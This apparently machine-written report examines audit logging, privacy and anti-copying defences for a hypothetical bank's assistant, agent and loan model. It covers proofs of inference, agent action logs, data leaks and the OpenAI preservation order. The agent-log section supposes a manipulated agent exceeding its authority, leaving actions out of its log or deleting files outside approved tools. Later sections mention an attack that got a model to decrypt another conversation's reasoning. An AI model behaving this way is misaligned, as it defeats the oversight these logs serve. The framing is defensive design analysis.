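Other methods need much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to all the model's intermediate results in a Merkle tree, then reveals only those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the proof is about 3.4 MB, while an older full proof for the same model took 388 seconds to create. Because the newer method checks only part of the calculation, it can miss a change elsewhere. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also uses commitments, and adds 0.97% to the time a model with 13 billion parameters takes to answer,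 plus 0.12% for checking.

A full proof would have shown only that the right model correctly processed an outdated rule. To help the customer, the investigator would still need the record of which document the system retrieved.

### Extra records for agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by using other software. Its log has to explain what it did as well as what it wrote. Suppose the bank lets the assistant file disputes and issue temporary refunds. One request could then produce these entries:

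| Step | What the log records | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks to dispute a payment of £85 | Who started the task? |
| 2 | The agent requests the payment details, and the access check allows it | Whose data did it read, and with what permission? |
| 3 | The agent requests a refund, and the access check holds it for approval | Did it try to exceed its authority? |
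| 4 | Employee 219 approves the refund | Who took responsibility? |
| 5 | The payment system returns a reference number | Did the refund actually happen? |

Each entry also needs a task number and a link to the step that led to it. Otherwise, an investigator could find a refund but not the request behind it, especially if one agent had passed the work to another.

The agent shouldn't write this log itself, because an attacker who manipulated the agent could then make it leave things out. *aiAuthZ* runs its access checks on a separate machine and logs every login result and every decision about a tool, including refusals. A series of refused refunds may be the first sign that someone has taken control of the agent. *Right to History* (2026) records agents' actions at the operating-system level, which could also catch an agent that deletes a file directly instead of using an approved tool.

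If the customer edits her question and asks for a new answer, the conversation splits into two branches, and a simple chain doesn't show which one she continued. *VCT* (2026) therefore links each question-and-answer pair to the one before it and keeps a final hash for every branch.

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying an answer. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that called other software, and in two of them, changing the batch changed the call. Account data can also change between the original run and the replay. An agent that repeated the March task in June would see the June balance and might issue a second refund. The log therefore has to contain the result of every tool call, so that an investigator can feed the old results back to the model without touching live accounts.

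## What audit logs cost and what new risks they create

If each of the bank's one million daily requests produces a 4 KB log entry, the log grows by 4 GB a day and reaches about 730 GB in six months. Two backup copies and a search index of similar size would bring the total to about 2.9 TB. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing all of it would cost less than $60 a month.

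Some chatbot logs grow faster than this. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes a database of the app developer Vyro AI that held 116 GB of user logs covering two to seven days, or 17 to 58 GB a day.

Logs of AI agents can be much larger. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to complete a task, and each step adds 4 KB of text. The model reads the whole history again at every step, so a log that stores the full input each time holds 4 + 8 + … + 40 = 220 KB per task, 55 times as much as for a simple question. One million such tasks a day would fill about 40 TB in six months. Storing each piece of text once and then referring to it by its hash would cut this to about 7 TB. Even 40 TB would cost about $800 a month at the same price, so the cost of storage is unlikely to limit how much the bank logs.

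### Delay, retrieval and review

Logging need not delay answers much, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype took only about 0.6 milliseconds per event. The bank has to decide whether the assistant should wait until the entry is safely on disk before it answers. If it waits, a fault in the log stops the whole service, but if it answers first, a crash can destroy the record of an answer that a customer has already read. Waiting makes sense before an agent pays a refund, but it makes little sense for a question about opening hours.

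Finding and anonymising old records can take far more work than storing them. According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that OpenAI expected to need about 12 weeks to anonymise 20 million chats for the lawsuit. The news organisations argue that OpenAI exaggerated the difficulty, because it had already removed personal details from 78 million chats.

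Human review costs the most. If the bank's staff read 0.1% of the exchanges and spent three minutes on each, the work would take 50 staff hours a day. At an assumed $40 an hour, that is $2,000 a day, or about $730,000 a year. Reviewing only complaints and refunds would be much cheaper, but would miss mistakes that customers hadn't noticed.

### A new store of personal data

The bank trained its model on 100,000 messages, but after six months its log would contain about 183 million requests. Many entries would also include account details that the interface had added to the prompt. Differential privacy in training does not protect any of this text, so a thief who got into the log could read it without attacking the model.

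Several companies have left such records open to outsiders:

| System | When it became public | What outsiders could reach | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Over a million log entries, including chats and secret keys | Database without a password |
| Chat & Ask AI | January 2026 | About 300 million messages from over 25 million users | Wrong settings in the app's storage |
| Lilli, McKinsey's internal chatbot | March 2026 | 46.5 million chat messages, by the finder's count | Unprotected interfaces and a database flaw |
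| 302.ai | October 2026 | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | Exposed cloud storage |

The security company Wiz found DeepSeek's database within minutes of starting to examine DeepSeek's public websites. Anyone who found the database could read the chats as plain text and take full control of it. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported the problem. The Chat & Ask AI messages included questions about suicide, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The researcher who found the messages copied a sample of a million.

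The McKinsey case is the closest to the bank's situation, because employees used Lilli for confidential work. The Stack reports that an AI agent built by the start-up CodeWall broke in within two hours, using $20 of tokens. But NHIMG notes that CodeWall published no proof of how many messages it had retrieved, and McKinsey found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) also reports no confirmed malicious access in the 302.ai case.

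These were ordinary security failures, but Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* argues that logging every interaction makes such failures worse. Hash chains would not have helped, because they reveal changes to a record but not whether someone has read it.

Logs can also record secrets by accident. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a fault in its software, which passes requests to language models. When a customer's safety filter returned a complete copy of a request, the log could include the passwords and keys sent with it. Anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

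Sending logs to an outside monitoring company gives them another place to leak from. In May 2026, hackers got into a cloud account belonging to one such company, Braintrust. The company told customers to replace the keys they used to access AI models, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

Parties to lawsuits also demand logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Chat logs could show how often ChatGPT did so.

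In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all its logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI did not say whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

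OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), wrote in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* that the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or businesses whose contracts meant that OpenAI stored nothing. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

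OpenAI (2025) objected that the news organisations had no evidence that deleted chats were especially likely to contain their articles. It added that compliance would take months of engineering work and break its promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

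The two sides later agreed to end the duty to keep new data from 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) set out what would happen to the chats OpenAI had already kept:

- OpenAI no longer had to keep them if the requests came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
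- It had to go on keeping the rest.
- It also had to keep both old and new chats from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, wherever the users were.

In October 2025, Lightcap said that OpenAI was still storing a limited set of data from April to September. Only a small legal and security team could access it, and OpenAI was not handing it to the newspaper or the court at that time.

#### The chats OpenAI had to hand over

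A separate dispute concerned chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business. The news organisations wanted 120 million of them. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million but later resisted handing over the whole sample. Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing court order on confidentiality adequately protected users' privacy.

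OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the company complied, with access controls to stop the newspaper from copying or printing irrelevant data. *ChatGPT Is Eating the World* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million chats, again without identifying details. So users who had never deleted anything also lost some control over who could read their chats.

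In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million chats in the agreed sample, and that it replaced another 731,402 after a "processing error". In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the copyright case needed a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

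### Duties to keep and duties to erase

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. These rules can conflict with the duty to log, but an organisation can refuse to erase data that EU or national law requires it to keep, or that it needs for a legal claim.

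For a credit-scoring system, the AI Act's logging duty will therefore give the bank a good reason to refuse an early request for erasure. But the duty covers only the events the log must contain, and data-protection law can override the six-month minimum. The Act normally imposes no logging duty for the customer-service assistant, so the bank needs another justification for keeping its chats. It could reasonably keep an exchange about a disputed payment for as long as the customer can bring a claim, but that reason is much weaker for a question about opening hours.

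OpenAI had a harder problem, because an American court order does not create a duty under EU law. It could argue that it needed the chats for a legal claim, but that argument would be weaker for the chats of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The agreement to exclude European chats removed most of this conflict from October 2025, but not for the months before.

Erasure can also hurt the person who asks for it. Suppose the customer who received the wrong deadline in March asked the bank in April to delete her chats, then discovered the mistake in June. If the bank had erased everything, neither side could show what the assistant had told her. The bank could reduce this risk by offering her a signed copy before it deletes its own.

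### Ways to reduce the risk

#### Redaction

Redaction software removes names, account numbers and other personal details before the bank stores the text, but it will miss some. If 100,000 requests a day each contain one such detail and the software removes 99% of them, 1,000 details still enter the log each day, adding up to 183,000 after six months.

Removing too much is also a problem. OpenAI's first version of the 20 million chats contained over 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January 2026, but the news organisations complained that it still hid some of their own names and web domains. In the bank's case, software that removed every date would hide that the customer had asked 101 days after the payment. Replacing her name with a code but keeping the dates would preserve the evidence, although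 someone who knew about her dispute might still recognise her.

#### Hashing

Logging only a hash of a text makes later erasure easy, but if the text is short or predictable, an attacker can recover it by hashing guesses until one matches. Suppose a message consists of "my new number is" followed by a phone number with nine unknown digits. A modern graphics processor can try all one billion possibilities in less than a second.

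The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value, called a salt, to each text before hashing it. It must keep the salt with the text, outside the log, and delete both together. An attacker who has only the hash would then have to guess the salt too, which is practically impossible. If the bank stored the salt in the log, the attacker could include it in every guess.

#### Destroying encryption keys

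Another method is to encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key. When a customer asks for erasure, the bank destroys her key and her entries become unreadable, even in old backups. The encrypted entries stay in place, so the hash chain still works.

The bank could erase a single chat if it used a separate key for each exchange, but with one key per customer it has to erase all of a customer's exchanges or none. A million 32-byte keys a day take up only 32 MB, or about 6 GB in six months. Destroying a key doesn't erase an exchange if anyone has kept a copy of the key, or if the plain text survives in a search index, a spreadsheet or a monitoring company's database. The bank also has to be able to pause key destruction when a court orders it to preserve records.

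#### Keeping different records for different periods

The bank could delete full conversations early and keep a shorter record for longer. According to tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak* (2026), the hosted version of LangSmith, a monitoring service for AI applications, keeps ordinary records for 14 days but those with user feedback for 400 days. A user who clicks "thumbs down" on an answer about mental health may therefore cause the service to keep the conversation for more than a year.

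Retention periods should depend on when complaints arrive. If the bank deleted full conversations after 30 days, it would no longer have the customer's March question when she complained in June. A short record could still show that the assistant had used outdated rules, but it wouldn't prove exactly what the assistant had told her. At 300 bytes per request, six months of short records would take up about 55 GB.

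#### Restricted access

Few employees need to read the log, so the bank can store it separately from the assistant, require two people to approve each search, and record who looked at what. These controls limit snooping and casual misuse, but they do not stop a court from demanding the data. They also fail if a programming mistake lets outsiders bypass the login, as CodeWall found with 22 of the interfaces to McKinsey's system.

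#### Zero-retention contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, an AI provider agrees not to store a business customer's prompts or answers. The court that ordered OpenAI to preserve data could suspend the company's promise to delete it after 30 days, but OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers whose data it had never stored. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that the order might lead paying customers to switch to providers whose retention promises it did not affect.

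The bank runs its own assistant, so it would need such a contract only if it sent text to another company's model or monitoring service. The contract would not cover the bank's own log. If the bank kept no log either, nobody could later check what the other company's model had produced.

### How much to keep

Storing a conversation creates the risk that someone will steal it or that a court will order the bank to hand it over. OpenAI warned in a letter to Wang, which Willison (2025) quotes, that anyone suing an AI company might be able to demand tens of millions of chats without first showing which were relevant. OpenAI also argued that 99.99% of the chats in its case were irrelevant, though Wang noted that the news organisations had not conceded this. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Duane Morris, warns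 that companies that merely use AI may also face broad demands to preserve data. Customers may also avoid asking for help with debt if they think the bank will keep everything they say.

But a bank that keeps only the records it considers important also decides what evidence its customers will have against it. Missing records can also make the remaining ones misleading. The news organisations allege that the deletions and replacements left OpenAI's sample short of some of the chats most relevant to their case, those in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web.

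The bank should keep full records where an answer could cost a customer money, such as in payment disputes, loans and refunds, until the deadline for complaints has passed. For most other questions, it can replace the full record after a few weeks with a short one that omits the text. The bank should delete records on a published schedule rather than let an employee decide about each chat, and deletion should stop automatically for any exchange that becomes part of a complaint or lawsuit.

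## How the three layers help and hinder one another

If the bank deletes its logs quickly, thieves and courts can obtain less data, but the bank may lose the records it needs to spot someone copying its model over several weeks. Each layer can strengthen or weaken the others, so the bank has to choose them together.

### Differential privacy and copying

A rival can still copy an assistant trained with differential privacy, but if the copy learns only from the assistant's answers, it keeps the same privacy guarantee for the original training data, because post-processing cannot weaken that guarantee. Account details that the interface looked up are not covered and remain at risk. If a customer sold the rival saved chats in which the assistant had quoted her balance, the copy might memorise it.

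Some restrictions work against both copying and training-data extraction. Log-probabilities, for example, help someone copy a model and also show an attacker how close it is to producing a secret. In their study of extraction risk, Liu and colleagues compared what commercial interfaces exposed. OpenAI's GPT-5 returned no probabilities and gave users no control over how the software picked tokens. Claude allowed some control but returned no probabilities, while Gemini allowed control and returned probabilities for up to 20 tokens. The bank can copy GPT-5's restrictions with little inconvenience to customers, because those using an app need neither feature.

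#### Why noise against copying is not differential privacy

*Caliber*, the defence that adds noise to a model's scores, scales the noise to the gap between the two highest scores. To provide differential privacy, the bank would have to scale the noise to the largest change one customer's data could cause in the scores, and track the privacy loss from every answer.

Suppose one training message could shift each model's list of scores by a distance of at most 0.01, and the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. One answer then gives μ = 0.01, which is excellent protection. But μ grows with the square root of the number of answers, so after a million answers it reaches 10, and an attacker who had collected them all could tell almost perfectly whether the message was in the training data. For an ordinary neural network, the bank wouldn't know the maximum distance one message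 could shift the scores.

The randomness in how a model picks tokens has similar limits. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) studies how well this randomness protects records that an assistant looks up while answering. If changing one record shifts any token's score by at most Δ, then picking a token at temperature T satisfies differential privacy with ε at most 2Δ/T. The factor of 2 arises because the change can multiply one token's weight by e^(Δ/T) and divide the total weight of all tokens by the same amount. For an answer of L tokens, ε is at most 2ΔL/T.

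With Δ = 0.1, T = 1 and 100 tokens, ε could be as high as 20. Raising T to 10 would lower it to 2 but ruin the answer, because a token whose score is 5 points above an alternative is 148 times as likely at T = 1 but only 1.6 times as likely at T = 10. When a customer asks for her balance, the answer has to depend heavily on her record, so Δ can't be small. Access controls therefore protect looked-up data better.

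### Differential privacy and logs

The privacy guarantee for training doesn't cover the raw prompts in a log, and a log of the training run can destroy that guarantee. An auditor who wants to repeat the run exactly needs its random seed, but anyone who has the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it. The bank can safely record the noise multiplier, the number of updates, the software version and the finished weights. It should not keep the seed, the list of messages in each batch or the gradients before noise is added.

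If the bank later trains new models on logged chats, it has to add their privacy losses to the first model's. If each model has ε = 2, a customer whose data went into five models has a total ε of up to 10. The original dataset had one message per customer, but the log may contain hundreds from each, so the bank also has to make the customer the unit of privacy.

Differential privacy works much better for statistics drawn from the log. Suppose the bank wants to publish how many customers ask about debt relief each week:

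1. It counts customers instead of messages, so one person can change the count by at most 1.
2. It adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. A scale of 1/ε gives pure ε-differential privacy.
3. It publishes only the noisy count and deducts ε from that customer group's budget for the year.

If the yearly budget is ε = 1, each week gets 1/52. The noise then has a scale of 52 and a standard deviation of about 74, which is less than 2% of a count of 4,120 customers but more than twice the count for a branch where only 30 people asked.

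These statistics can't help settle a dispute about one answer, because the noise hides the individual record that the investigator needs. So the bank still needs the exact log, with strict limits on who can read it.

### Finding copiers without keeping everything

OpenAI's account of the July campaign shows why detection may need several weeks of records. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. It had seen 4,000 suspicious users by 25 July and 15,000 by 28 July, when it stopped the operation. With only a week of records, OpenAI couldn't have traced the activity to its beginning. Copiers also change their methods. Anthropic says Moonshot AI used several types of account, which hid the coordination, and later switched to extracting Claude's reasoning.

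A zero-retention service limits this kind of investigation. The provider can still run its classifiers while processing a request, and the contract may let it keep details such as the time, the account and the number of tokens. But when it learns of a new trick, it can't search last month's prompts for earlier uses. A reasonable compromise for the bank is to keep account and device details for, say, 90 days, even if it deletes the chat text sooner. It would lose some evidence of what copiers asked, but could still link their accounts.

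The log is also ready-made training data for anyone trying to copy the model. A rival could get 200,000 questions and answers by stealing less than five hours of the bank's records, without going through any of the checks at the interface. If the log includes full reasoning traces, the stolen records are even more useful. The bank should encrypt the traces and store them separately from the rest of the log.

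### Hidden reasoning and customers' records

A business that rents a model from another company can record only what that company returns. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so the business may be able to log less than a tenth of what the model wrote. Services that run agents can hide even more, including their internal steps.

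O’Shei objects that hiding reasoning makes failures harder to trace. OpenAI defines protected reasoning as the model's "internal record for working through a task", which supports his point because an investigator would want to see exactly that kind of record. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), reasoning can also reveal risks that the final answer does not.

Any customer who can log a trace can also train on it or sell it, which is a problem for the provider. Traces are also imperfect evidence, since a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer. In the disputed card payment, the version number of the retrieved document was enough to explain the mistake. The objection is therefore stronger for an agent that takes 30 steps and makes an unexpected refund than for an assistant that answers one question.

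Rewritten traces are a poor compromise. The rewriting model that Ma and colleagues tested also corrected mistakes, so a customer's log could contain sound reasoning that the original model never produced.

A better option is to give customers an encrypted trace that only an independent auditor can open:

1. The provider encrypts each trace with the auditor's public key, so neither the customer nor the provider can decrypt that copy.
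2. It signs a hash of the encrypted trace together with the answer, and the customer stores everything in its own log.
3. In a dispute, the customer sends the entry to the auditor, who reads the trace and reports the relevant findings without handing over the text.

The auditor could work in what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a clean room, an isolated environment for sensitive information. A "clean team", whose members take no part in competitive decisions, could do the reading. The method also suits zero-retention contracts, because the provider doesn't have to store the trace. A trace of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 KB, so it would roughly double the size of a typical log entry.

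The archived copy should be encrypted with a key that the model's own servers don't have, because the campaign against OpenAI worked by getting a model to decrypt reasoning from another conversation. OpenAI said in a public statement carried by CyberScoop that other companies' models had the same weakness. Anyone who stole the auditor's key could still read every trace in any log they obtained, so the auditor should change keys often.

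The signature stops the provider from replacing a trace later, but not from supplying a false one at the start. *CoIn* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a provider inflates the bill by overstating the number of hidden tokens or padding them with worthless text. A trusted auditor checks the number of tokens and whether their content makes sense. The method detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%, but neither check establishes that the reasoning led to the answer.

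### Experiments on combined defences

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 image classifiers to test whether defences still work together. They combined DP-SGD at ε = 3 with three ways of proving ownership:

- A backdoor watermark teaches the model to give chosen labels to 100 unusual images.
- Radioactive data contains tiny changes to 10% of the training images, which the owner can later detect in a model trained on them.
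- Dataset inference leaves training unchanged and tests whether a suspect model treats the owner's training images differently from new ones.

The watermark columns show how often the model gave the chosen labels. For radioactive data, a score above 0.01 counted as a successful detection.

| Images | Watermark, no DP | Watermark, with DP | Radioactive data, no DP | Radioactive data, with DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
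| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97% | 36% | 0.284 | 0.091 |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 99% | 30% | 0.191 | 0.11 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 97% | 12% | 0.202 | 0.19 |

With ten possible labels, 12% is close to chance. A model has to memorise the unusual images, and DP-SGD's clipping and noise prevent this. Radioactive data survived because many images push the model in the same direction.

Dataset inference worked as well with differential privacy as without it, but it also wrongly flagged models trained independently on similar data as stolen. A bank whose competitors receive the same kinds of messages therefore shouldn't rely on it.

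Adding an ownership check to a differentially private model lowered its accuracy by at most three percentage points. DP-SGD alone lowered accuracy far more on CIFAR10, from 92% to 38%. Szyller and Asokan chose a network that supported all the methods, and other differentially private methods do better on these images.

Weakening one defence to help the other didn't solve the conflict. Applying DP-SGD only to the main data and training on the watermark images without it worked better. The watermark recovered to 97% on MNIST and 99% on FMNIST, but only to 67% on CIFAR10. Szyller and Asokan question whether the resulting model is still private. The bank's model should be, provided the bank invents the watermark examples without using customers' messages. The extra training steps then use only public examples and weights that DP-SGD already protects, so the privacy guarantee still holds under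 the post-processing property.

Other pairs conflict too. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool by training it on deliberately altered inputs. When Szyller and Asokan combined it with the backdoor watermark, the watermark survived, but accuracy on altered images fell from 69% to 51% on FMNIST and from 82% to 65% on CIFAR10. Adversarial training also made radioactive data undetectable.

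#### Predicting a conflict

Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of computation. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes Def\Con, a quick way to predict which pairs will work together. If two defences apply at different stages, Def\Con predicts a conflict when the earlier one depends on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, a backdoor watermark depends on the model memorising odd examples, so DP-SGD defeats it by limiting memorisation. If both defences apply at the same stage, Def\Con predicts a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset and so overrides the earlier one.

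Def\Con correctly predicted the outcome of seven of eight combinations from earlier research, but wrongly predicted that DP-SGD would defeat radioactive data. On 30 combinations that Duddu and colleagues tested themselves, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on pairs that work and on pairs that conflict) was 86%. Assuming that defences at different stages are compatible scored 36%, which is worse than guessing.

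The method doesn't account for the protected model's accuracy, so a pair can pass even if the model is no longer useful. The tests also covered only image classifiers and didn't include audit trails. The bank can still take some guidance from the reasoning. Private training shouldn't weaken a watermark that the software adds to answers afterwards. But a watermark based on a rare trigger might not survive in a rival's copy if the rival trained it with clipping and noise.

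### Three configurations for the bank

Suppose the bank runs three separate systems: a tool that helps staff find rules and summarise cases, the public assistant, and the loan model.

| Layer | Staff tool | Public assistant | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Not needed without training on customer data | Yes, with the customer as the unit | Yes, if tests by group are satisfactory |
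| Defences against copying | Logins and request limits | Hidden scores and reasoning, limits, linked accounts | Identity checks and no exact scores |
| Audit trail | Every search and customer file opened | Full for disputes, short for most other chats | Full for every decision |

The staff tool can use an existing model and put the relevant case file into the prompt. Since the bank doesn't train the model on customers' messages, DP-SGD would reduce accuracy without protecting anyone. If the bank later fine-tuned the model on those messages, it would need differential privacy, because an employee entitled to open one customer's file may have no right to see another's.

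Staff should see the full reasoning, which can help them catch mistakes. An employee could copy it, but the bank knows who its users are and can limit their requests. The more serious risk is an employee looking up a neighbour's account, so the log has to record who opened which file and why.

The public assistant needs all three layers. Anyone with an account can question it, and the bank trained it on private messages, so differentially private fine-tuning is worth some loss of accuracy, especially if the prompt supplies fees and deadlines. The bank should hide log-probabilities and reasoning from customers but keep the reasoning for disputed answers in an encrypted part of its log. It should not alter answers, because that could mislead honest customers, or add watermarks, which have been too unreliable in tests to justify the effort.

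Differential privacy can have little effect on the loan model's estimates. Duddu and colleagues mention a method that adds noise to the finished weights. It works for logistic regression, where a formula limits how much one record can change the weights, but it doesn't cover neural networks. Suppose the bank has 100,000 past applicants, scales each applicant's inputs to a maximum length of 1, and uses a standard penalty of strength 0.001 to keep the weights small. With three parameters and ε = 1, the average length of the noise is 3 × 2 / (100,000 × 0.001 × 1) = 0.06. Noise of that size changes an applicant's estimated chance of repaying by at most 1.5 percentage points.

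The bank must still compare error rates between groups of applicants before using the private version. Duddu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a yes-or-no classifier can't be private, fair and highly accurate all at once. The log should contain the released weights, which reproduce each score exactly, but not the original weights or the noise.

Defences against copying can do little to protect such a simple model. Explanations make copying even easier, because telling an applicant that one missed payment lowered her log-odds by 2 reveals one of the model's weights. The bank should give her the main reasons in words and keep the exact figures for an official review. It shouldn't withhold the reasons or alter her score to frustrate a copier, because a wrong score could lose her a mortgage, which is a more serious harm than the business the bank would lose to a rival's copy.
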